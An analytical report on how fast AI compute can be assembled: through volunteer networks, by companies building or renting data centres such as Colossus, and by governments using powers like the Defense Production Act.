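Home graphics cards could add the most computing power. The machines in the five middle stages of Pluralis-8B averaged about a third of an H100's 16-bit peak speed. A million of them would match roughly 350,000 H100s, or 220,000 after the loss of efficiency, which is about 15% of Colossus 2's capacity. Finding a million would be difficult, since requests to join Pluralis-8B came from only 612 internet addresses. Naik thought renting servers was probably cheaper than paying for a home network's electricity, unless the owners donated it.

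University clusters are few and small by commercial standards (the two described earlier had only hundreds of GPUs each), but their internal links make them much more useful for training than the same number of GPUs in home computers. University machines have also been shared quickly before. In 2020 the COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium brought together machines from American national laboratories, universities, NASA, IBM, Google and Amazon. *COVID-19 Diagnostics, Tools, and Prevention* counted 36 active projects. The consortium gave separate projects time on existing machines, which is much simpler than joining the machines for one job.

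Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only the calculation Bitcoin requires, so an AI project would have to throw them away. The power connections are worth far more. Epoch AI cites a network speed of 943 million trillion calculations per second and, for one company's efficient machines, an energy use of 15 joules per trillion:

943 million × 15 joules per second ≈ 14 gigawatts

14 gigawatts could run enough Nvidia GB200s to provide the computing power of about 17 million H100s, half of all the AI compute sold by mid-2026. But many sites are unsuitable, and converted sites usually need better cooling and faster network links.

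Several cryptocurrency miners have already moved into AI computing. CoreWeave began by mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose miners used graphics cards. In 2024 the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to refit about 200 megawatts of its sites for CoreWeave's AI chips. IREN, another Bitcoin miner, signed a $9.7 billion contract in 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Such conversions relieve a shortage of electricity, but the operator still has to buy AI chips, which are scarce.

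### Volunteers in 2020

Folding@home is the best test of how quickly volunteers can assemble computing power. The project simulates how proteins move, using computing time that volunteers donate. In 2014 it was the biggest distributed computing system, at 18 × 10^15 FLOP/s (Naik, 2014). When the COVID-19 pandemic began, it started simulating the virus's proteins. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months.

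They put its peak speed at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, five times that of the fastest supercomputer of the time. This figure is cautious because they assumed every device was slower than a card released before 2015. Epoch AI cites 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. About 15,000 H100s could match the lower figure in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At the estimated rate of mid-2026, chip makers sold the equivalent amount of compute in about four hours.

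Communication was hardly a problem because the researchers had divided the simulations into independent pieces. Each piece took a volunteer's computer from tens of minutes to a few days, and the computer contacted the project's servers only at the start and end. The same million devices would have been far less effective at training one large model.

There is much less evidence on how long the volunteers stayed. Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices over a three-day window, which shows the peak but not how quickly participation declined. The Pluralis run had about 60 contributed machines at a time and 669 arrivals over five weeks, which implies that a machine stayed for about three days on average. Others were waiting to replace those that left, so the capacity held steady. An AI project would need the same supply of newcomers, and it might not attract as many people as a pandemic did.

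Botnets could be as large as Folding@home, but the data on them are poor. Naik cites a count of about 2,000 control points in January 2014, which isn't enough to tell how many computers the operators controlled. A botnet of a million ordinary devices would have about as much computing power as Folding@home had at its peak, and would be hard to use for training for the same reasons.

### How far could internet training grow?

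In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this soon, but doubts that the organisers can gather enough chips.

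To judge how many computers an AI project might gather over the internet, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin. At the higher estimate of its peak, Folding@home could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that networks training AI over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but would probably not reach the scale of frontier training runs this decade.

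The lower comparison is generous because it assumes that a training run would use every operation the volunteers' machines could perform. Pluralis-8B's training ran at 24% of its machines' peak speed. At that rate, the Folding@home run would total 5 × 10^24 FLOP, though modern graphics cards would raise this figure.

Epoch AI probably also overestimated the starting point. It estimated that the network that trained Covenant-72B did 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s of useful work, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 7 × 10^16 for 17 participants, so the gap is more than 4,000-fold. The leading companies have little reason to help close this gap, because they can afford data centres that use the same chips more efficiently.

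## How quickly can one company build up its compute?

A company that wants more compute can build data centres, rent chips that someone else owns, or take chips from another part of its own business. The table compares the three routes.

| Route | Time until the chips are working | Example | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Four months at best, usually one to four years | SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, about 1.5 million H100e | Chips, buildings and power, mostly in advance |
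| Renting | Weeks for chips that already run, a year or more for planned ones | Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e | About $3 per H100e-hour in 2026 |
| Internal reallocation | Hours to months | Anthropic's nightly switch from inference to training | The revenue or research that the chips supported |

### Colossus, from start to operation

The best-known case of fast construction is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI built before the company became part of SpaceX. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, claimed that the work took 122 days "from start to finish" (Michigan Public, 2024). Nvidia, which supplied the chips and the network, gives the same number.

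| Date | Progress at Colossus 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Work starts, counting back 122 days from 2 September |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 H100e running |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100e |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 H100e |
| 1 May 2025 | The first 150 megawatts arrive from the grid |
| 22 July 2025 | 280,000 H100e |

The chip counts come from Epoch AI. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* says xAI doubled the site in another 92 days. That would put the second 100,000 chips in early December 2024, eleven weeks before Epoch AI's date. Epoch AI allows for errors of three months in its dates, so the two accounts are compatible.

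xAI saved time by starting with an existing building, on a site that the appliance maker Electrolux had left. Nvidia says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, so most of the 122 days probably went on preparing the building, its power and its cooling.

Power was the slowest part. At 1,450 watts each, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts, and the utility had not yet built a substation that could deliver it, so xAI ran the chips on temporary gas turbines. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the utility was still reviewing a request for another 150 megawatts. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) dates the first grid connection to 1 May 2025, eight months after the chips began running.

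Even that connection was built quickly. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, xAI built two substations at its own expense, for $24 million each, and cut the construction time from the utility's usual 12–18 months to 97 days. The first 100,000 H100s cost about $2.5–3.2 billion at the prices given earlier, so each substation added less than 1% to that cost.

The 122 days do not include the time needed to raise the money and make the chips. xAI said it had raised $6 billion in May 2024, the month work seems to have started. Chips take about 16 weeks to go from fabrication to shipping, so much of the first batch must have been in production by then or very soon afterwards. A company with an empty building and plenty of gas turbines, but no chips already on order from Nvidia, could not have matched the schedule.

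### How long larger sites take

Many large sites take several times as long. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. These are mostly projects on the scale of a gigawatt, about seven times the power of the first phase of Colossus 1, so comparing them with the 122 days makes xAI look faster than it would be at the same size.

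Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is a fairer test. SemiAnalysis judged that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, the data-centre builder Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Epoch AI's record of the site starts in late February 2025 with no chips running and reaches 280,000 H100e less than eight months later. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, the site did not pass a gigawatt until between July and November 2026, 17 to 21 months after the record starts. That is faster than most large projects but well within the range GlobeSt reports.

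xAI again avoided waiting for the grid. After objections in Memphis, it bought a former power plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines temporarily. *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that in March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and that 27 temporary turbines were already running outside that permit. A developer that follows this example accepts the risk that a regulator or court may shut down its power supply.

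### The largest single site

Epoch AI finds that the record for the most compute in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table shows some of the record-holders.

| Date | Data centre | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
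| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's November list of data centres, and the others come from the June analysis that found the trend. That analysis used only ten records, so the growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 3.3-fold growth a year, but when its researchers repeatedly varied the sizes and dates at random within their likely errors, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Colossus 2 has kept up with the trend, since growth from 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100e in 26 months is a doubling every 6.7 months.

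In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site could reach 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion could reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. These dates are based on the companies' plans, and Epoch AI notes that delays are more likely than early completion.

The record also doesn't measure the largest training cluster. An operator may divide one site among several customers, as SpaceXAI does with Colossus 2, or connect several sites for one job.

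### Anthropic rents Colossus 1

Renting can be much faster than building if the chips are already running. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic couldn't serve all its customers and had strictly limited their use of its Claude models. On 6 May it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent all of Colossus 1, gaining access "within the month" to more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. It doubled some customers' usage limits the same day, crediting both this deal and other recent ones.

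Epoch AI puts the site at 280,000 H100e in its data and rounds this to 300,000 elsewhere. The lease added about a quarter to the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Neither company has said exactly when Anthropic gained control of every chip. According to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), capacity was "ramping in May and June" at a reduced fee, so the full handover may have taken up to two months.

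The full price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That also paid for part of Colossus 2, which Anthropic had added later in May, and the companies have not published a separate price for Colossus 1. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, put the combined total at about 325,000 GPUs. If the roughly 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 are GB200s, they are worth about 270,000 H100e, and the two sites together supplied Anthropic with about 550,000. The price per hour was then:

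$1.25 billion ÷ (550,000 H100e × 730 hours) ≈ $3.1 per H100e-hour

That is more than twice the $1.34 that Epoch AI estimates large buyers on long contracts paid at the end of 2025. Market prices had risen only about 30% since then, so Anthropic probably paid most of the difference to get so many chips at once. New GB200s with the same computing power would have cost $7–9 billion, less than eight months' rent at the full rate. But Anthropic would have had to wait for them and find a building and power supply.

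The deal has since grown. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, the monthly payment will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. If the price per H100e hasn't changed, that will pay for about 1.4 million H100e, more than three-quarters of what Colossus 1 and 2 held in November. Rental prices rose sharply during 2026, so the actual capacity may be much smaller.

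As a partial check, SpaceX's accounts show that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue, or about $1.7 billion a month. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. The amount is between $1.25 billion and $3.1 billion a month, as one would expect while SpaceX was still handing over chips.

### What long contracts leave for others

Colossus 1 was an unusual opportunity because its owner had a large working site and was willing to give it up. Customers more commonly have to wait, because they are mostly reserving chips that have not been made yet. Amazon agreed to supply Anthropic with up to 5 gigawatts, of which nearly 1 gigawatt should be ready by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom will start to arrive in 2027.

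These reservations last for years. CNA reports that Anthropic is committed to Google until July 2033 and to Amazon until April 2036, and must pay both even for capacity it doesn't use. About 80% of the $518 billion in Anthropic's September prospectus was impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company has reserved another $125–150 billion of capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031.

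If a cloud company has already promised chips to Anthropic, a new customer can't count on getting them by offering more. Anthropic has little reason to release them, since it must pay either way. A company that needs a large amount of compute within weeks has to look for owners with spare capacity, short contracts about to end, or customers willing to sublet.

The SpaceX contracts are much easier to end. Either side can give 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027, so chips worth up to $3.1 billion a month could go to other users between April and June. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told American regulators that the shortage would make it easy to find other customers for the chips. But it had a reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic and so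 didn't have to file the contracts.

Under the same clause, Anthropic could lose in about three months the compute it gained in weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, according to which the arrangement would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Reportedly, neither company had given notice by 17 November.

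### Moving chips inside a company

A company that already owns chips can reassign them instead of building or renting more. SpaceXAI did this before it leased out Colossus 1. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as saying the company had "already moved training to Colossus 2". By April 2026, Colossus 2 held about 560,000 H100e, as much as both sites together at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI could therefore give up Colossus 1 and still have as much compute for its own work as four months earlier, although it later rented out part of Colossus 2 as well.

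Google and Meta have more chips to move, but neither has published how many it has moved or how long this took. Epoch AI thinks Meta's AI division has probably received a growing share of the company's compute since mid-2025, mainly because of Zuckerberg's promises to new researchers.

Google's internal work outside DeepMind, such as search and advertising, used about 0.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its cloud customers used 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. If Google had given DeepMind all 0.7 million, DeepMind's compute would have risen by nearly half. To give DeepMind more, Google would have had to take chips from paying customers, some of whom have contracts that last into the 2030s.

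Meta had about 0.9 million working H100e outside its AI division. Moving them there could in principle have almost doubled the division's compute, but those chips support Meta's advertising business. Renting the same amount would have cost about $10.5 billion a year at the late-2025 price for large contracts, or 5% of Meta's advertising revenue, and about 12% at the price Anthropic paid for Colossus. Renting makes more sense than taking chips from advertising if Meta expects to lose more advertising revenue than it would pay in rent. From late 2025, Meta signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't prove that Meta followed it.

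Moving chips between inference and training costs less and can take only hours, as Anthropic's nightly switch at Project Rainier shows. Lasting changes usually come from deciding where new chips go, which lets a fast-growing company change its priorities without taking chips from anyone. The share of OpenAI's compute that went to R&D fell in 2025, but its researchers still gained a great deal of compute because the company's total H100e more than quadrupled that year. By the end of the year, more than three-quarters of the fleet was less than a year old.

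### Why chips are not interchangeable

A manager who wins a dispute over who gets chips may still be unable to use them, because developers write much of their low-level software for one kind of chip. Code for Nvidia's GPUs, for example, won't run efficiently on Google's TPUs until engineers adapt it. Alibaba's engineers had to do this kind of work for the XPU-A.

Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and UA.News reports that it has built software that distributes work among these and AMD's chips. This flexibility helps explain why it could start using Colossus 1 so quickly. A developer that had only used Google's TPUs would first have needed to prepare its models for Nvidia hardware.

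Memory and networks also cause difficulties, and Colossus 1 had problems with both. It held several generations of Nvidia chips. Its 220,000 GPUs amount to about 280,000 H100e, so roughly one in six must have been a Blackwell if the rest were Hoppers. In a synchronised training run, the faster Blackwells would have to wait for the Hoppers. Engineers who had divided a model to fit the H200's larger memory would also have to divide it differently for the H100.

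*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that SpaceX had also struggled with delays when it tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site's ageing network equipment is a likelier cause than distance, since a signal crosses ten miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Nvidia praised the same site's network in 2024, saying that it maintained 95% of its data throughput while training a very large Grok model. Nvidia sold the network and was describing traffic inside one site with fewer chips, so its statement doesn't contradict Bloomberg's report. It shows that xAI had trained models there, although later headlines suggested that the site was useless for training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic uses the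 site for inference. That suits the hardware much better, because separate requests don't have to wait for one another.

### How fast OpenAI has grown

OpenAI's record shows how quickly a company can build up compute mainly by renting from several suppliers at once. These figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of each year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
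| Computing power | 103,000 H100e | 386,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e |

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, or 17-fold in two years. In 2025 the company added 1.36 million H100e. That is nearly three times the capacity of the largest single data centre at the end of that year, so no developer could have added that much by expanding one site.

OpenAI's plans for 2026 are consistent with similar growth. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. If OpenAI got 30% more computing power per dollar than in 2025, it would have about four times as much in total. Higher rental prices may have reduced that increase, depending on how much capacity OpenAI had already reserved at older prices.

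Growth may be slower in 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity that year. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025. If computing per watt also rises by a third each year, computing power will have grown about 3.3-fold a year.

Needing that much electricity also limits where OpenAI can expand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates 30 gigawatts at about 90% of Britain's generating capacity, so 12 gigawatts would be more than a third of it. In the United States, companies plan their largest sites in states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

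### How long can the leaders outgrow everyone else?

A developer can grow faster than the world's total only by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total (fourfold a year against threefold), so after *t* years:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The next table adds a slower case, with the 3.3-fold growth implied by OpenAI's forecast and the 2.6-fold growth of the world's stock in the year to June 2026.

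| Years | Fourfold growth, total triples | 3.3-fold growth, total grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 41% | 36% |
| 5 | 84% | 66% |

In the first case, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 100% after about five and a half years, which is impossible unless everyone else gives up their chips. In practice, they would reach a limit sooner. At the end of 2025, DeepMind, Meta's AI division and SpaceXAI together used about 20% of the AI compute in operation, Google's and Meta's other internal work used 10%, and Chinese companies owned 6%. If these groups kept their shares, at most 64% would remain for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies would reach that level in four years.

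Competitors may also try to get more than their present shares. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and decides how much of it to rent to Anthropic. Other customers have long contracts, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't simply buy out. The two companies could still take most of each year's new chips, but they would have to outbid Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have some of the largest incomes in the world.

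Once the two companies can no longer gain share, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital expenditure to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. That expenditure may be about $1 trillion in 2027, and it could keep growing that fast from there only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

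Money is not yet the immediate limit for the two leaders. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, enough to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for more than two years. But Anthropic's filing for the offering listed about $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It can pay for these only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying large sums.

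Growth would also slow as projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers once needed only to rent a few machines, then had to order tens of thousands of chips, and now increasingly depend on new data centres and chip factories. Companies also prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, so they can check whether one investment has paid off before making the next.

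The growth rate then depends on how long each step takes. A company that expands tenfold per step grows 3.2-fold a year if a step takes two years and 2.2-fold if it takes three. To keep growing fourfold a year, it would have to complete every step in 20 months, about as long as SpaceXAI took to build Colossus 2 to its present size.

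## How quickly could a government gather compute for one project?

A government can build, rent or buy compute as a company does, and it can also order companies to serve it first. It would need such orders to gather compute quickly, because governments' own computers are much smaller than commercial ones.

### What governments already run

The US Department of Energy owns the largest public supercomputers in the country and uses them for science and nuclear weapons research. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the department's supercomputers and data and use them to build AI models for science. A month earlier, the department had announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

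The European Union had chosen 19 AI factories by October 2025, which are public supercomputing centres that give researchers and startups access to AI chips. The European Commission also plans up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

The table converts these machines to H100e using their chip counts and data-sheet speeds, and compares them with the 1.475 million H100e at Colossus 2.

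| Public machines | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora (United States) | about 100,000 | 7% |
| Solstice (United States, announced) | about 250,000 | 17% |
| JUPITER, Europe's fastest machine (Germany) | about 24,000 | under 2% |
| Five gigafactories (European Union, planned) | up to 1.3 million | 86% |

The gigafactory figure is based on chips as fast as the GB200. Even with chips that fast, all five gigafactories together would have less computing power than one American company already has at one site.

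China launched "East Data, West Computing" in 2022 to put data centres in inland regions with cheap electricity and connect them into a national network. State telecom companies, local governments and private firms own sites in it, so the network's size doesn't show how many AI chips the state could use at once. All the AI chips in China, including private ones, are equivalent to 2 to 3 million H100s, which is at most about twice the computing power of Colossus 2.

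The Pentagon has requested much more, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the 2027 fiscal year, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Half of that, spent on chips at the GB200 prices given earlier, would buy 1.4 to 1.8 million H100e, about as much computing power as Colossus 2. But the money is part of a $350 billion request that Congress would have to pass separately from the regular budget, on a party-line vote. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls future defence funding highly uncertain now that Democrats are about to take over both houses.

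### What American law allows

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed in 1950 during the Korean War. Presidents have since used it well beyond wartime. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists Covid-19 supplies, baby formula and hurricane relief among its uses. The Clinton and Bush administrations also used it to make energy suppliers keep serving California's utilities. That may be the closest precedent for redirecting cloud computing, since electricity and gas, like cloud computing, are services that customers need continuously.

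| Legal means | What a project could get from it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Any chips or cloud capacity for sale | Routine |
| Priority orders (Title I) | A place at the front of the queue | Routine in defence buying, including software and IT services |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | A set share of a cloud company's capacity or a chip maker's deliveries | Rare since the Korean War, and untested for AI compute |
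| Loans and purchase commitments (Title III) | New factories, power equipment and data centres | Minerals, munitions, energy and medical supplies |
| Demands for information (Title VII) | A list of chips and training runs | Reporting by AI developers under a 2023 order that Trump later repealed |

Priority orders are the most familiar of the Act's powers. An agency attaches a rating to its order, and the supplier must meet the delivery date ahead of its commercial customers. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers. Baker Donelson's *The Defense Production Act* reports that agencies issue millions of these orders. If the Pentagon rated an order for AI servers, the server maker would have to put it first and would pass the rating on to Nvidia. But the legal duty would apply only within the United States, and TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, while much of the memory comes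 from South Korea.

An order for cloud computing has a firmer legal basis than one for a new product. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that suppliers may normally reject a priority order for something they don't sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent out AI chips, so they couldn't use that exception. A company that uses its chips only for its own advertising or chatbot could argue that it doesn't sell computing, although the Commerce Department can override the exception.

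To take a fixed share of everyone's capacity, the government would need the broader power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". It used this power during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, but has rarely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies in the pandemic. Under Title I, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in any other way without badly disrupting the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The present chip shortage would make both findings easier to defend.

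### What lawyers dispute

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might have made. If it wanted the same model without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of its product and that it sells no version without them. If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, that would be much closer to demanding a new product, which the law doesn't clearly allow.

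Federal agencies have claimed the power to force companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power explicitly. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical when presidents claim very large powers from vague wording, as when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress wrote this Act specifically to let presidents direct industry, and its allocation clause is very broad.

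The Anthropic dispute didn't settle any of this. When the company refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*. An order for raw computing power would avoid the hardest questions in that dispute, because it wouldn't require a company to change a model or its safety rules. But it would raise the question of how much of a company's capacity the government can take before an order becomes a seizure.

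### Payment, seizure and expiry

Companies that receive orders under the Act have a right to payment, and the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A fair price would be hard to agree on in a shortage. An H100e-hour cost large buyers about $1.34 at the end of 2025, while Anthropic paid about $3.1 per H100e-hour for Colossus in 2026. Customers who lost their capacity might get nothing, since the Act protects suppliers from claims over contracts they broke to comply with an order.

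Seizing a whole data centre would be much harder to justify. The Defense Production Act originally let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't take over steel mills without authority from Congress. Other laws give presidents wider powers over factories and communications facilities in wartime, but no court has decided whether those laws cover AI data centres.

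Title III would help with a long build-up because it lets the government promise to buy the output of a factory that doesn't exist yet. Chip makers would want such a promise before they doubled their capacity. But the Act's normal limits are tiny for such a build-up. A purchase programme of more than $50 million needs an act of Congress unless the president waives the rule in an emergency. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for all its work under the Act, as much as the five hyperscalers spent on capital projects every 12 days in the third quarter of 2026.

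Most of the Act could also expire soon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections with no expiry date. One covers voluntary agreements, which let companies coordinate for national defence with some protection from competition law. Rival developers could therefore still agree to pool their chips if the compulsory powers lapsed.

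A bill to renew the Act until 2031 passed its House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would be a weak restraint on an AI project, since the president decides when to declare a national emergency. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would be a stronger restraint, limiting control of civilian distribution to one year, with one possible extension of 180 days.

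### The "AI Manhattan Project" estimate

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that a training run by an American national project could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, the size that Epoch AI had earlier thought feasible by 2030. They assumed that the government would start the project, merge private companies' AI resources and spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They were testing what would be physically possible and did not claim that such a project was likely or wise.

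Their first calculation starts from money. Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.8%, came to about $244 billion a year in 2025. They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% going to hardware that gets 30% more cost-effective each year. At an H100's 16-bit speed, a dollar bought 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. They doubled this for 8-bit arithmetic and assumed 40% utilisation over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

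0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho's second calculation starts from the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. They extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and projected that the United States would have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on these chips would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the usual formula gives 1.8 × 10^29, which is closer to their headline figure.

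The chip forecast now looks too low. About 24 million H100e had gone to the United States by the middle of 2026, and on current trends the total passed 27 million in the third quarter. So the chips for such a run probably exist more than a year earlier than forecast, although some have yet to be installed. But collecting them would be hard, because a run on all 27 million would leave almost nothing for the country's chatbots, recommendation systems and other AI services for more than three months.

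Berg and Ho's power estimate, by contrast, is too low. They estimated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, which gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. That is about 3,650 H100e per megawatt, three times as many as Nvidia's GB200 allows. They assumed 40% utilisation, and their result makes sense only if they also multiplied the power by 40%. But a chip that reaches 40% of its peak speed in training still draws most of its rated power. At the GB200's efficiency, the project would need about 22 gigawatts, or roughly 18 sites the size of Colossus 2. A government could hardly build that much in one place by 2027, so it would have to link many sites for a single training run.

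Much of the acceleration in their estimate comes from merging existing resources, with no extra spending. They calculated that the largest project would have four to five times as much compute after a merger, enough to bring its progress forward by about a year. They warned that developers can't jump to a training run 1,000 times larger than the last. Teams first do a series of smaller runs to find out what breaks, and extra chips shorten that series only a little.

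### The merger in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario describes a merger of this kind. It is fiction, though its writers gave reasons and forecasts for each step. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. It is meant to keep the US ahead of China's national project while OpenBrain takes time to make its models safer.

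AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading company's compute will increase 40-fold by December 2027, as the world's stock of compute grows about tenfold and the company's share of it rises fourfold.

The five largest real developers together used about 38% of the working total at the end of 2025, well below the scenario's 50%. Unless their share grows a lot before the merger, the government would also have to take chips from cloud customers or from businesses such as advertising. The forced sale would go well beyond a priority order, and companies would certainly challenge it. The scenario shows what a merger might involve, but it isn't evidence that one could happen quickly.

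### What China could do

China's government has more ways to apply pressure outside the courts. It controls the big telecom companies, and private technology firms depend on its goodwill. It has already decided how quickly Nvidia's H200s may enter the mainland. A 2010 national defence mobilisation law also lets the state requisition civilian property during a mobilisation, with compensation. Beijing is not publicly known to have used that law to take AI chips, so the speed of such a requisition is as untested as that of an American allocation.

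Beijing's larger difficulty is that China has too few chips. If it could take every AI chip in the country, it would have 2 to 3 million H100e, and the chips are of several makes that need different software. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei could make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia by 2028. Epoch AI also finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock, so a war over Taiwan wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between the two countries.

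### A worked example for the United States

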